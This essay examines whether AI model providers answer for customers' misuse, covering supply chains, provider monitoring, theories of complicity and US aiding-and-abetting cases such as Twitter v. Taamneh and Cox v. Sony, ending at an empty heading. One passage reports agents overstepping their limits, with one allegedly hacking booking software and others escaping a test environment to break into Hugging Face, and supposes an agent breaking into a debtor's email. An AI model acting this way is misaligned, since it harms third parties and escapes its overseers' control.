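# Should AI Model Providers Be Responsible for What Their Customers Do With Them?

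## Who supplies a model, who uses it, and what responsibility can mean

The debate over provider responsibility for misuse concerns how far a company that develops an AI model should answer for what other people do with it. Providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic train large models that write text and computer code, then sell access to businesses and individuals. Most customers want help with ordinary work, but some use the models to defraud people, break into computers, harass someone or plan violence. Victims, courts and legislators then have to decide how much responsibility, if any, the provider bears.

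Banks, gun dealers and telephone companies have long faced versions of this question, because they too supply things that criminals need. Most sellers of tools can't see how buyers use them, but a model provider often runs the model on its own computers and could, in principle, read every request. Whether it can do so in practice depends on how the customer accesses the model.

A hypothetical start-up collects overdue debts. Its software sends each debtor's name, balance and payment history to a provider's model, which writes a message that the start-up emails under its own name. The founders have mixed in debts that people had already paid or never owed, so some of the demands are fraudulent, and nobody at the provider knows.

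### The supply chain

Several firms may stand between the developer of a model and the person who receives such an email. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023) describes such software services as groups of organisations that each keep control of their own component while supplying it to the others. For a language model, the chain usually starts with the provider. A cloud host, which rents out computers, may run the model. A business customer builds a product on it, and end users work with the product. In the invented case, the end users are the start-up's own staff. The people who get the demands are outside the chain. They have no contract with anyone in it and probably don't know which provider's model wrote the emails.

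NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, observed in *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) that these parties have different degrees and kinds of control. A provider's control consists of what it can see, stop and undo.

A provider has the most control when it sells hosted access directly, because the customer's software sends requests through an API (application programming interface) to a model on the provider's machines. According to *Your data*, a page of OpenAI's developer documentation, the company by default keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Customers can have their content left out of those logs if OpenAI approves. In exchange, they must make sure their own users follow OpenAI's policies. A provider can therefore agree by contract not to look at a customer's content, though OpenAI still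 scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse material and reserves the right to end a customer's exemption when it needs to investigate severe risks.

A provider can cut off a customer fairly easily, but blocking one of that customer's end users is harder. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, automated classifiers sort GPT-5 requests by risk. A customer that repeatedly crosses a high threshold gets errors and a warning email, and if the requests continue, usually for seven days, OpenAI cuts off its access to the model. OpenAI can block an individual end user only if the customer attaches an identifier to each request, which OpenAI recommends but does not require. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* leaves the same choice to the customer and asks for hashed identifiers, which are scrambled so that they reveal no name. The provider therefore knows who its customer is, but knows each end user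 only by an identifier, if at all.

Even full logs would not have exposed the debt-collection fraud, because a demand for $400 reads the same whether or not anyone owes the money. The start-up's ledger and the debtor's bank statements would show whether the debt is real, but the provider has neither. In requests about dangerous biology or chemistry, the area in which OpenAI says it may currently block individual identifiers, more of the danger shows in the text itself. How much a provider can see therefore depends on the type of wrong as well as the type of access.

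The power to undo harm is the weakest of the three at every link in the chain. A provider can close the start-up's account in a minute, but it cannot recall the emails or return anyone's money.

When a customer uses a model through a cloud host, the host can see much of what the provider otherwise would. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers models from many providers through its Bedrock service. It copies each provider's software into accounts that the provider cannot enter, so according to AWS's *Data protection*, providers have no access to Bedrock's logs, customers' prompts or the model's replies. Providers can still set conditions on access, and Anthropic requires human review for Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. As of late 2026, AWS's *Data retention* says that customers who want to use these models, except those with special approval, must let AWS keep prompts and outputs for up to 30 days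 and possibly have people review them. AWS does the reviewing and passes nothing on to Anthropic. An earlier version of *Data retention* described a setting, compulsory for certain models, under which AWS could share the data with the provider. Working out who could have noticed a fraud on Bedrock therefore requires knowing which version of the rules applied when it happened.

AWS can also suspend a customer, and its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* makes customers responsible for whatever their end users type in. Contract terms of this kind apply all along the supply chain. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers people who reach Claude through cloud companies and authorised resellers, as well as the end users of other firms' products. It bans fraud and "abusive debt collection".

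A customer may also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on the customer's own examples to change how it behaves. A provider that hosts the fine-tuning keeps a good deal of control. OpenAI, for example, does not offer its zero-retention option for fine-tuning jobs, and it can withdraw the finished model as it can any other on its machines. But fine-tuning makes the model's behaviour partly the customer's work. If the start-up trains the model on the past letters that brought in the most money, and those happen to be the most threatening ones, the start-up has taught the model to threaten, even though the provider built it.

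Resale puts another party between the provider and the user. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers' models, sends a provider at most a hashed identity for each end user. If OpenRouter's own customer supplies no identifier, all of that customer's end users look like a single account, and a block triggered by one can affect them all, according to OpenRouter's *User Tracking*. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined unauthorised resellers they call shadow APIs, which use their own credentials to sell access in regions where the provider does not do business. Of the 17 they identified, 15 were run by individuals with no transparent identity. A provider checking its logs would find the reseller's account but nothing about the buyers.

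Buyers also can't be sure which model they are using. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 endpoints (addresses that each claim to serve a named model) from three of these services, using a fingerprinting method that identifies a model by its characteristic answers, and 11 failed. The method is probabilistic, so a failure does not prove substitution, but it does mean that a harmful output sold under a provider's name may have come from a different model. Anthropic's policy forbids unauthorised resale, but Anthropic can enforce it only when it can find the reseller.

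Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (2024) treats openness as a spectrum. Open-weight models lie towards the open end because people can download their weights, the numbers that training produces and that make the model work. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on private hardware, fine-tune it and pass it on. The provider cannot log or stop the requests or recall the copies, so the decision to release is its last point of control. A cloud host that runs the model for a customer might still be able to monitor its use, but AWS, which keeps flagged traffic for OpenAI's other models on Bedrock, exempts the open-weight gpt-oss models from that rule.

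### Five senses of "responsible"

Saying that the provider "is responsible" for the fraudulent demands could mean several things, each of which needs different evidence. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart illustrated the word's different senses in the 1960s with a story about a drunken sea captain who loses his ship. *Responsibility in the Thought of F.A. Hayek* retells the story, in which the captain counts as responsible or irresponsible depending on the sense of the word. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, credits Hart and the philosopher Joel Feinberg with showing that writers kept switching senses without realizing it, so weak claims went unnoticed. Philosophers disagree on the number of senses, and Vincent counts six in *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts*, but five are enough for an argument about providers.

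- Causal contribution. The provider's model wrote the demands, and without it the start-up might have sent fewer or less convincing ones. This is a matter of fact and carries no criticism. A storm can be responsible for a flood.
- Moral blame. The provider did something wrong, for instance by carrying on after it learned of the fraud, or by taking care not to learn.
- Owing compensation. The victims can make the provider pay. This need not follow blame: as Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* explains, one dispute over AI agents is whether companies should pay for any harm their agents cause or only for harm that reasonable precautions would have prevented.
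- Being punishable. The state may convict and sentence the provider. Criminal law normally asks for a guilty state of mind, and Just Security's *Artificial Guilt* concludes that merely knowing about someone else's crime is generally too little to convict a helper.
- A duty to prevent. The provider ought to be taking steps now, before anyone has been harmed. It can do everything this duty asks and still see a fraud succeed.

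A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, illustrates the difference between several of these. According to Just Security, a self-driving car struck and killed a pedestrian while driving itself. The company's system was in control of the car, so the company's causal contribution is hard to dispute. Prosecutors nevertheless found "no basis for criminal liability" on the company's part. They charged the backup driver, who had a duty to watch the road and take over in an emergency but had been distracted by a streaming device. The decision did not settle whether the company had been careless in how it ran its cars, or whether it owed the victim's family money, because those questions depend on different tests.

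A model provider is usually further from the harm than that company was, because a customer's choice comes in between, but its causal, moral and legal responsibility still differ in the same way. When the debt-collection start-up sends its first false demand, the provider has contributed causally but is hard to blame. Suppose a debtor then sends the provider proof that the debt never existed, and the provider files the letter and keeps serving the account. The provider's causal role in the next demand is the same as in the first, but its moral position is much worse, and its legal position may be too.

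### Misuse, model faults and uninstructed action

The invented start-up is a case of misuse because its founders knowingly use a working model to commit a wrong. If they instead supplied honest records and the model made up a balance, or told a debtor that missing a payment is a crime, the fault would be in the model. Finding the source of an error can take work. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider* (2026) points out that the provider, the application's developer and the user each control different components, and that a change to one can alter how the others behave. A false balance, for example, might come from the model or from the software that feeds it the ledger.

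An agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself with access to websites and accounts, might also do harm that nobody asked for. If the start-up told an agent to improve its recovery rate, the agent might break into a debtor's email to find out where the money is. Axios reports that a user in Australia asked an agent to get a place in a fully booked fitness class, and the agent allegedly broke into the booking software and took away somebody else's place. In the most serious known example, which involved no customer, agents that OpenAI was running in internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026 got out of their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI calls these actions "unintended".

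When a customer misuses a model, someone other than the provider has chosen to do wrong and can in principle be held responsible. When the model is faulty or does something no one told it to do, there may be no such person, so the case for looking to the provider first is stronger. The categories overlap. For example, a model that readily drafts threats of arrest for anyone who asks is faulty, and the customer who asks is misusing it.

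### Four positions

Four views of what providers owe recur in the debate over misuse, and it is possible to hold more than one of them.

- Providers are neutral platforms, which supply a general-purpose tool to everyone on the same terms, much as a telephone company does. The customer who commits the fraud answers for it, and the provider answers only for wrongs of its own.
- Providers should police themselves. Each company decides what its customers may not do, watches for breaches and cuts off offenders, without government telling it how.
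- Providers should share regulation with government, an arrangement known as co-regulation. Government sets the duties, companies work out how to meet them, and an outside body checks whether they have.
- Providers should refuse to supply certain capabilities, or to serve certain customers or uses, however good their monitoring is. Some harms, on this view, are too grave or too hard to stop for a provider to count on catching them once access has begun.

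## When supplying a tool makes the supplier a party to the wrong

Each of the four positions assumes an answer to the moral question of when helping a wrongdoer is itself wrong. Philosophers call such wrongful help complicity. The person who commits the wrong is the principal, and the one who helps is the accomplice. Courts apply their own tests of what a helper must know or intend, and a supplier can be morally complicit without being legally complicit.

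In *On complicity and compromise: a précis*, Lepora and Goodin (2017) define complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that somebody else commits. If a supplier is guilty of anything, it is usually complicity. Lepora and Goodin separate complicity from two things that people confuse with it. Partners who carry out a robbery together are co-principals, and each is fully responsible for it. Someone who pardons a robbery years later may do wrong, but contributes nothing to the robbery.

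### Whether an accomplice must make a difference

In *Complicity and Causality* (2007), the legal philosopher John Gardner argues that every accomplice contributes causally to the wrong, but does so through the principal. Someone who pays a hitman causes a death, yet only the hitman is the killer. Gardner has more trouble explaining help that the principal didn't need. If a friend lends tools to a burglar who could have got in without them, Gardner counts the friend as complicit if the tools did assist the burglary. Otherwise, the loan was a failed attempt to assist, which may be wrong but isn't complicity.

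In *Complicity*, Christopher Kutz (2000) bases responsibility on intention instead. His best-known example is the bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many aircraft took part that no single crew made a difference to the result. Kutz still holds each airman accountable, because each intentionally took part in the raid. Most people would likewise call a burglar's lookout a party to the burglary, even if he never had to shout a warning and may have changed nothing.

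Sellers fit this theory badly. Kutz describes a gun dealer who sells a shotgun to a bank robber without making the required check of the man's police record. A guard dies in the robbery, and Kutz asks whether the "they" who robbed the bank includes the dealer, who presumably wanted only a sale. Kutz separately discusses people who aid a wrong without meaning to promote it, and calls what they do "facilitation". Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, would widen Kutz's principle to cover people who participate knowingly, but it is a stretch to call selling a shotgun participation in a robbery.

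Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, think that Kutz conflates participating with contributing. A householder who gives money to a Boy Scout at the door contributes to the troop's project without joining the troop. They hold that a person is complicit if she contributes voluntarily and knows, or is to blame for not knowing, that she is contributing and that the other person is doing wrong. They also judge her by what she could have expected when she acted. On this view, a backup assassin who never fires is complicit because she would have been needed if the first gun had jammed.

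The accounts disagree about a shopkeeper who knowingly sells a knife to a man planning an attack, if the man then leaves the knife at home and uses a hammer. For Gardner, the shopkeeper is not complicit in the attack unless the sale helped or encouraged it in some other way, though making the sale may still have been wrong. For Lepora and Goodin, he is complicit because the knife might well have been the weapon. Kutz's main principle doesn't apply to him because he never joined the plan. Lepora and Goodin's account is the most useful to a supplier, who has to decide whether to sell before anyone knows which weapon the man will use.

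### Grading complicity

Complicity comes in degrees, and Lepora and Goodin make the blame for it depend on four factors:

- how bad the principal's wrong is;
- how far the accomplice is responsible for contributing, which depends on whether she acted voluntarily and on what she knew or should have known;
- how large her contribution was, or might have been;
- how far she shared the wrongdoer's purpose.

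A supplier is not to blame, however terrible the crime, if she acted involuntarily or could not have known what she was contributing to. If she only lacked the criminal's purpose, she is less blameworthy than a supplier who shared it, but she can still be to blame.

Lepora and Goodin break down the size of a contribution further. Its centrality is the probability that the wrong, if it happens, will happen in a way that requires the contribution. If there is a 70 per cent chance that a burglar will get in by forcing the door with a borrowed crowbar, and a 30 per cent chance that he will get in through an open window, the loan of the crowbar has a centrality of 0.7. Proximity concerns how many chances and choices lie between the contribution and the wrong, and irreversibility concerns whether anyone can undo the contribution's effects. Lepora and Goodin also ask whether the accomplice helped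 to make the plan or only followed it, and whether she adjusted her help to what the wrongdoer was doing.

Under the formula, an accomplice can be more blameworthy than the principal. In one of Lepora and Goodin's examples, Sam makes Jim shoot a woman by threatening to kill Jim's wife. Jim does the worse thing, but he does it under duress, so more of the blame is Sam's. Nobody can measure most of the quantities in the formula, and it is better for comparing cases than for scoring a single case. Lepora and Goodin say that an accomplice has "a case to answer", so the formula doesn't give a final verdict. She may have a good answer, for instance that her help did more good than harm.

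### The argument against the supplier

Applied to someone who sells or lends a tool, the argument for shared blame has four premises:

1. The supplier contributes to the wrong.
2. The supplier knows this, or should know it.
3. The supplier could withhold the tool at reasonable cost.
4. Anyone who contributes to a wrong in these circumstances shares the blame for it.

A supplier's contribution to a wrong is a reason to ask whether the supplier is a party to it, but settles very little by itself because contribution is so easy to show. Even a baker who sells a burglar his breakfast contributes to the burglary. In *Neutral Business Assistance and the Limits of Complicity Under International Criminal Law*, Hajdin (2023) finds that even apparently trivial help can usually count as aiding a crime. He argues that courts should therefore weigh the harm that flows from ordinary trade against the social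 value of cooperation. He is writing about atrocities, but the point also holds for burglary.

Suppliers have most reason to contest the premise about knowledge. A chain of kitchen shops knows that, over the years, somebody will stab somebody with one of its knives. But it doesn't know who or when, so it can act on that knowledge only by no longer selling knives. Adding "or should know" seems to bring in a duty to investigate that nobody has argued for. Lepora and Goodin limit the phrase to things the person could have found out and should have spent the time and effort to find out. That is sensible, but it leaves open how much effort a seller owes, which is what most real disputes are about.

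Withholding a tool also harms people. If the shop stops selling knives, cooks lose more than attackers do, and if it questions every buyer, it insults many innocent people. So "reasonable cost" has to include the harm to honest customers as well as the shop's lost profit. This is a strong objection to a general ban, but it gives the shop little reason to sell to someone whose harmful purpose is plain.

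Finally, a seller may accept the first three premises and still deny any share of the blame because she never intended the harm. Lepora and Goodin answer with the case of someone who hands Sam a match, knowing that Sam will use it to kill. She intends only to hand over a match, but she knowingly helps to carry out Sam's intention, and they don't think she can wholly separate her intention from his. Good intentions may lessen her blame or form part of a justification. Gardner would consider some justifications earlier, before deciding whether she is an accomplice at all. On his approach, a seller with a good enough reason may not be complicit, while Lepora and Goodin would call her complicit but justified. This disagreement makes little difference to the seller's conduct.

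### Three sellers

A shop sells a kitchen knife to a stranger, who stabs his neighbour with it. The knife was central to the attack and the attack was grave, but the shopkeeper had no way of knowing what he would do. She therefore isn't responsible for contributing to a wrong, and under Lepora and Goodin's formula she bears no blame. She also couldn't have withheld this knife without refusing customers in general.

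Now suppose the customer wants to buy the same knife at the same price, and says at the till that he is going to stab his neighbour that afternoon. If the shopkeeper believes him and sells it anyway, every premise of the argument holds: she knows what she is contributing to, few choices remain between the sale and the stabbing, and she would have lost one sale by refusing. If the plan horrifies her, she is less to blame than someone who wanted the neighbour dead, but she is still to blame.

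A locksmith who teaches an evening class to people he doesn't know falls between these cases. He may suspect that one student in several hundred will misuse the lessons, but he can't tell which one, and that student would still have to make many choices of his own before committing a burglary. But the locksmith can't take the knowledge back once he has taught it. Even so, it would be hard to call him complicit on those facts alone.

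Small changes to the case would change the verdict. If a student asks how to open the lock on a particular house while its owner is away, the teacher has heard nearly what the shopkeeper heard. If a quick check of names would have shown that a student was a convicted burglar, the teacher resembles Kutz's gun dealer and can be blamed because he should have known.

### Three excuses

Gardner denies that a user's choice breaks the link between the tool and the harm just because it is free, though suppliers often argue that it does. He accepts that an abnormal intervening act can stop someone from counting as the cause of a death. But he thinks the possibility that the hitman will change his mind after taking the money is causally no different from the possibility that the wind will change after someone throws a ball. The hitman's choice makes him the killer, and the person who paid him is still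 an accomplice. Free choice does matter, because each further decision makes the harm less certain. This weakens the case against the locksmith a good deal, but hardly affects the case against the shopkeeper who heard the threat.

The argument "If I don't, someone else will" is harder to dismiss. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, Glover (1975) discusses a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist thinks the work should not happen, but says truly that another scientist would take the job if he didn't. Glover argues that asking "what if everyone did that?" doesn't refute him, because a full description of his act includes the fact that someone else would take the job. If everyone in exactly that position accepted, the outcome would be the same.

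Glover, who judges acts by their consequences, looks at side effects instead. A scientist who refuses the job can do more useful research, and a refusal on principle may make the work slightly less respectable among colleagues. Some effects reinforce themselves, which Glover calls spirals. For example, a party that loses votes looks hopeless and so loses more. He concedes that side effects won't always outweigh the reasons to take the job, and that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be right to take it.

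Gardner also rejects the excuse, using the example of an arms dealer. The dealer must justify his own sales, and he can't simply subtract those a rival would have made. He can appeal to the rival's sales only if he trades in order to prevent them, and a dealer who trades for profit does not. This seems right as a reply to the claim that replaceable help is no help at all. Katz similarly argues that a consumer's purchase can contribute causally to a wrong without affecting whether it happens. But Glover's concession still matters when someone is choosing a policy. If refusal would change nothing, there is less reason to impose heavy burdens on honest customers for its sake. Whether a wrongdoer would find another supplier is a question of evidence, and the next shop may refuse to sell a knife to a man who has announced a stabbing.

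The last excuse is that too many people were involved to blame any one of them. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, calls this "the problem of many hands" in government, where many officials contribute to a decision in different ways. He argues that blaming whoever is at the top, or everyone collectively, distorts responsibility. He prefers to ask what each person causally contributed and whether they acted willingly, so the number of people involved does not by itself excuse anyone.

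Glover argues that people who cause a harm together are each responsible for their fraction of it, however small. In his example, a hundred bandits each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week, feeling guilty, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, yet they all go hungry again. The argument suits harms that come by degrees, such as hunger, rather than all-or-nothing harms, such as a stabbing. For all-or-nothing harms, Lepora and Goodin use the example of a firing squad whose four bullets strike at once. No single shot was needed, but any one of them would have killed the victim if the other guns had jammed.

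When several parties contribute to a wrong, each has a better excuse if knowledge is divided among them as well as the work. If a wholesaler knows that an order is odd and the delivery firm knows that the address is false, neither may know enough to suspect a crime. Each can then fairly plead ignorance, unless one of them should have asked the other.

### When the tool composes an answer

All these sellers except the locksmith with the inquisitive student supply the same thing to everyone. An AI model writes a new answer to each request, and that answer may fit a wrongdoer's particular plan. Such an answer is a larger contribution to the wrong by Lepora and Goodin's factors, because it can supply a missing step, be adapted to the wrongdoer's progress from one question to the next, and leave the wrongdoer fewer choices to make before the harm occurs.

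A human adviser who tailors help in this way also learns what the person wants. The locksmith can't explain how to open a particular back door quietly without understanding what the student is after. A model, however, can fit its answer to a request while, in most cases, nobody at the provider reads either. The provider's contribution resembles that of the locksmith who answers the question, but what its staff know may be closer to what the first shopkeeper knew. They also don't share the wrongdoer's purpose and had no part in making the plan.

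The moral case against the provider rests mostly on what its staff should have known and what precautions they should have taken. They can foresee that some people will ask for help with crimes, and they can often build a system that detects and declines such requests. Declining also blocks less legitimate use than it would for the shop, which can't sell a knife that cuts only bread, because a provider can refuse one request and still serve the same customer's others. The provider will sometimes make mistakes and refuse legitimate requests, such as those from a novelist or a locked-out tenant.

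Whether a provider can recognize a wrong depends heavily on how the request is worded. If the debt-collection start-up asks for an ordinary letter demanding $400, the provider can't tell from the request that anything is wrong. But if it asks for a letter that will stop a woman who has already paid from checking her records, the request describes the wrong. A provider that hosts the model has a chance to catch that request. Like the locksmith after class, a provider that has released open weights can't step in later, so it can only train the model beforehand to refuse.

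## The law of aiding and abetting applied to model providers

A provider can deserve moral blame for a customer's fraud without having legally aided and abetted it. Aiding and abetting law holds one person liable for helping another commit a wrong, and in US criminal law the helper can receive the same punishment as the person who committed the crime. Courts have been reluctant to hold a business liable for selling an ordinary product to a customer who misused it, so they want strong evidence of what the seller knew and intended.

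### An act of help and a guilty state of mind

Prosecutors must prove that somebody committed the crime and that the helper acted to assist it with a guilty state of mind. The act can be small, and helping with one stage of the crime is enough. But a bystander who watches a burglary and does nothing has not aided it, unless he had a legal duty to step in.

Most disputes are about the state of mind. Suppose a man hires a van and uses it in a robbery. The clerk who rented it to him might have been in any of these positions, from least to most guilty:

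- Negligence. The clerk never thought about robbery, though a careful clerk would have.
- Recklessness. He saw a serious risk that the man was planning one and rented him the van anyway.
- Wilful blindness. He thought a robbery very likely and made sure not to find out.
- Knowledge. The man told him.
- Purpose. He wanted the robbery to succeed, perhaps because he was getting a share.

US courts treat wilful blindness as a form of knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court required that the defendant believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The manufacturer in that case had copied a rival's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. Merely failing to investigate does not meet this test. A provider that agrees not to keep a customer's prompts, to protect the customer's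 privacy, is therefore not wilfully blind for that reason alone.

A careless clerk may owe the victims money for negligence, but he has not aided and abetted a robbery. The case is harder if he knew and didn't care. According to Just Security, criminal aiding and abetting typically requires the purpose of seeing the crime succeed. Juries may infer that purpose from what the clerk knew and did, since nobody can observe it directly.

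### When a seller joins the buyer's crime

The leading US cases on sellers began with *United States v. Falcone* (1940), in which prosecutors charged people who sold sugar, yeast and cans that ended up with illegal distillers. The charge was conspiracy, which requires an agreement to commit a crime, but courts still use the case when they discuss aiding and abetting. Judge Learned Hand, writing for the appeals court, thought a seller must not only know what the buyers would do but also "in some sense promote their venture himself". The Supreme Court also ruled for the sellers, on the narrower ground that the evidence did not show that they knew of any conspiracy.

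Three years later, in *Direct Sales v. United States*, the Supreme Court upheld the conspiracy conviction of a drug wholesaler that had sold morphine by mail to a small-town doctor in South Carolina. Federal officials had told the company that an average doctor used no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year, but it eventually sent this one 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month. It also offered discounts that encouraged large orders. The Court distinguished morphine from sugar. Anyone may buy sugar, so a large order proves little, but the law restricted morphine, and the doctor's orders made no sense unless he was supplying addicts or dealers. The Court concluded that the company had gone beyond indifference and was actively encouraging the trade.

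Most language model output is closer to sugar, an unrestricted good. A provider would move closer to the wholesaler's position if it sold a capability that the law restricted and urged a customer to buy more of it when the customer's requests had no plausible lawful explanation.

*Rosemond v. United States* (2014) gives the modern federal rule. Someone fired a gun during a marijuana deal that went wrong, and prosecutors argued that Justus Rosemond was guilty even if another man had fired it. The Supreme Court held that a helper must take an affirmative step to further the crime and must intend to facilitate it. The intent must cover the whole crime, so Rosemond had to know about the gun early enough to walk away.

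In a footnote, the Court declined to decide the case of a gun-shop owner who sells to a criminal "knowing but not caring how the gun will be used". This case closely resembles that of the shopkeeper who sells a knife to a man who has said he will stab someone. Moral philosophers readily blame her, but it is less certain whether she has the intent that federal criminal law requires.

### Backpage and FedEx

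Two federal prosecutions of businesses with criminal customers ended very differently. In 2018, the Justice Department seized Backpage.com, a classified advertising website, and charged seven people with crimes including facilitating prostitution under the Travel Act. That charge was for committing an offence directly, but according to Just Security it requires intent similar to that for aiding and abetting. According to the indictment, Backpage's employees removed explicit offers of sex for money from advertisements before publishing them, coached advertisers on wording that would pass moderation, and capped the number of reports the site sent to a child-protection centre. Two officers pleaded guilty. A jury convicted three more in 2023, but convicted one of them, the co-founder Michael Lacey, only on a money-laundering charge.

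Prosecutors charged FedEx in 2014 for delivering drugs for online pharmacies that sold to anyone who filled in a questionnaire. Drug enforcement officials, the Food and Drug Administration and Congress had warned the company about such pharmacies. Prosecutors alleged that it kept shipping after learning that some of the owners had been arrested or convicted. UPS had settled similar allegations for $40 million, but FedEx went to trial before a judge without a jury. Four days in, the government dropped the case without explanation. The judge had just asked to hear from two drug enforcement agents who were in regular contact with FedEx and had never told it to stop shipping for any online pharmacy.

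The dropped prosecution of FedEx sets no precedent, but Just Security identifies three differences between the Backpage and FedEx cases. Backpage's staff gave detailed help with particular advertisements, whereas FedEx only carried parcels. Backpage's advice on evading moderation was useful mainly to people selling illegal services, while FedEx gave the pharmacies the same delivery service as everyone else. Backpage had also built its business around prostitution advertisements, pursuing that market when Craigslist left it, whereas the pharmacies were a small part of FedEx's business.

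A general-purpose model resembles FedEx's delivery service in whom it serves and what the business is for, but its help can be at least as detailed as anything Backpage's employees provided. That detail counted against Backpage because a person who rewrites an advertisement to hide a crime has to understand the crime. When a model does the rewriting, the detail is not evidence of what any employee understood. A prosecutor would need other evidence, such as an instruction to make the model more willing to help fraudsters or a marketing plan aimed at them.

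The Justice Department took a similar position in August 2025, when Matthew Galeotti, then the acting head of its Criminal Division, said in a speech that "developers of neutral tools, with no criminal intent" should generally not be held responsible for other people's misuse. He was speaking to the cryptocurrency industry but added that the law is "technology neutral". The speech describes how federal prosecutors intend to use their discretion, so it doesn't bind courts or state attorneys general. It also gives little guidance on when a tool stops being neutral.

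### Civil suits over other people's wrongs

A victim who sues for money has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not, and civil courts have sometimes been readier to infer a guilty state of mind. The usual starting point is *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983). Bernard Welch, a burglar, killed the physician Michael Halberstam during a break-in at Halberstam's home. Linda Hamilton, who lived with Welch, had kept his accounts and typed his letters as he sold stolen goods over five years. She was not at the burglary and had not planned it, but a federal appeals court held her liable for the death. It set out three elements:

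1. The person whom the defendant helped committed a wrongful act that caused an injury.
2. The defendant was generally aware, when helping, of having a role in illegal or wrongful activity.
3. The defendant knowingly and substantially assisted the wrong.

The court weighed six factors to decide whether the help was substantial: the nature of the wrong, the amount of help, whether the defendant was present, the defendant's relation to the wrongdoer, the defendant's state of mind, and how long the help lasted. Hamilton's absence favoured her. But her bookkeeping helped turn stolen goods into money, it went on for years, and the court did not believe she was unaware of where the goods came from. She didn't need to know about the killing to be liable, because violence is a foreseeable result of burglary.

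The Supreme Court applied this framework to technology companies in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). Relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an antiterrorism law. They argued that the companies knew the group used their services, did too little to remove it, and had algorithms that recommended its posts. The Court unanimously rejected the claim. The companies had given the group no special treatment, and the algorithms matched all kinds of content to whoever seemed likely to want it. The link between the services and the attack was also remote, and the Court held that the weaker the link, the more evidence of deliberate help a plaintiff needs.

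Citing *Direct Sales*, the Court suggested that a company might still be liable if it provided a routine service in an unusual way, or sold goods so dangerous that supplying them to terrorists amounted to helping an attack. A model that writes part of an attack plan also has a closer link to the attack than a website that hosts propaganda. But if the model would have given anyone the same answer to the same prompt, the provider can still argue that it gave the attacker no special treatment.

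*Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025) concerned general knowledge that some customers break the law. Mexico sued US gun manufacturers over weapons that reached drug cartels. Because a federal statute protects gun makers from most suits over criminal misuse, Mexico tried to show that the companies had aided and abetted illegal sales by dealers. The Court had little doubt that some dealers made such sales and that the manufacturers knew it. But Mexico had not identified particular criminal transactions that the manufacturers had helped with, and the Court unanimously ruled against Mexico. A model provider that knows only that some fraction of its customers are fraudsters is in much the same position as the manufacturers.

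### What Cox v. Sony adds

The most recent of these rulings involved far more specific warnings. Cox Communications provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a firm working for Sony and other music companies sent it 163,148 notices, each identifying an internet address linked to apparent music piracy. Cox sent warnings and suspended accounts, but in that period it terminated only 32 subscribers for piracy, and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox said its warnings and suspensions had ended 98 per cent of the piracy identified in the notices. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion. An appeals court set aside the amount but agreed that Cox was liable for contributing to its subscribers' piracy.

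On 25 March 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable, but for different reasons. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a service provider is liable for its customers' infringement only if it intended its service to be used that way. A copyright owner can prove this intent in only two ways. The owner can show that the provider induced infringement by actively encouraging it, as some file-sharing companies did when they promoted their software to pirates, or that the provider tailored the service to infringement, meaning that the service has no substantial lawful use. Cox did neither, and on this view a provider is not liable just because it knew about piracy and failed to stop it.

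Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought the majority had ruled out ordinary aiding and abetting liability without good reason. She pointed out that under the majority's rule, an internet company could sell a connection without fear of liability to a customer who says a rival cut him off for piracy. In her view, a court may sometimes infer intent from knowledge alone, if a person acts while certain, or substantially certain, that harm will follow. For example, someone who hands over a gun knowing that the recipient will shoot a person with it can be liable without wanting anyone hurt. She still sided with Cox, because she thought the music companies could not prove such an intent. Their notices identified connections, which many people in a household, coffee shop or dormitory may share.

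Ochoa (2026) writes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the majority seems to have rejected a test lower courts had used, under which knowledge plus a material contribution was enough for liability. This helps model providers considerably when their customers infringe copyright, but less when their customers commit fraud or murder. The majority was interpreting a copyright statute that does not expressly mention helpers, and it was unwilling to go beyond the Court's earlier copyright decisions. Criminal codes do expressly cover helpers.

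The facts also differ. The Court stressed that internet companies know little about how people use their connections and can't directly control it. A provider that hosts a model receives the request and generates the reply, and it can often decline one request without closing the account. Sotomayor's opinion may have more influence outside copyright because she described the general law of aiding and abetting, but an opinion of two justices does not bind other courts. A provider defending a fraud case would probably rely more on *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson*.

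### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

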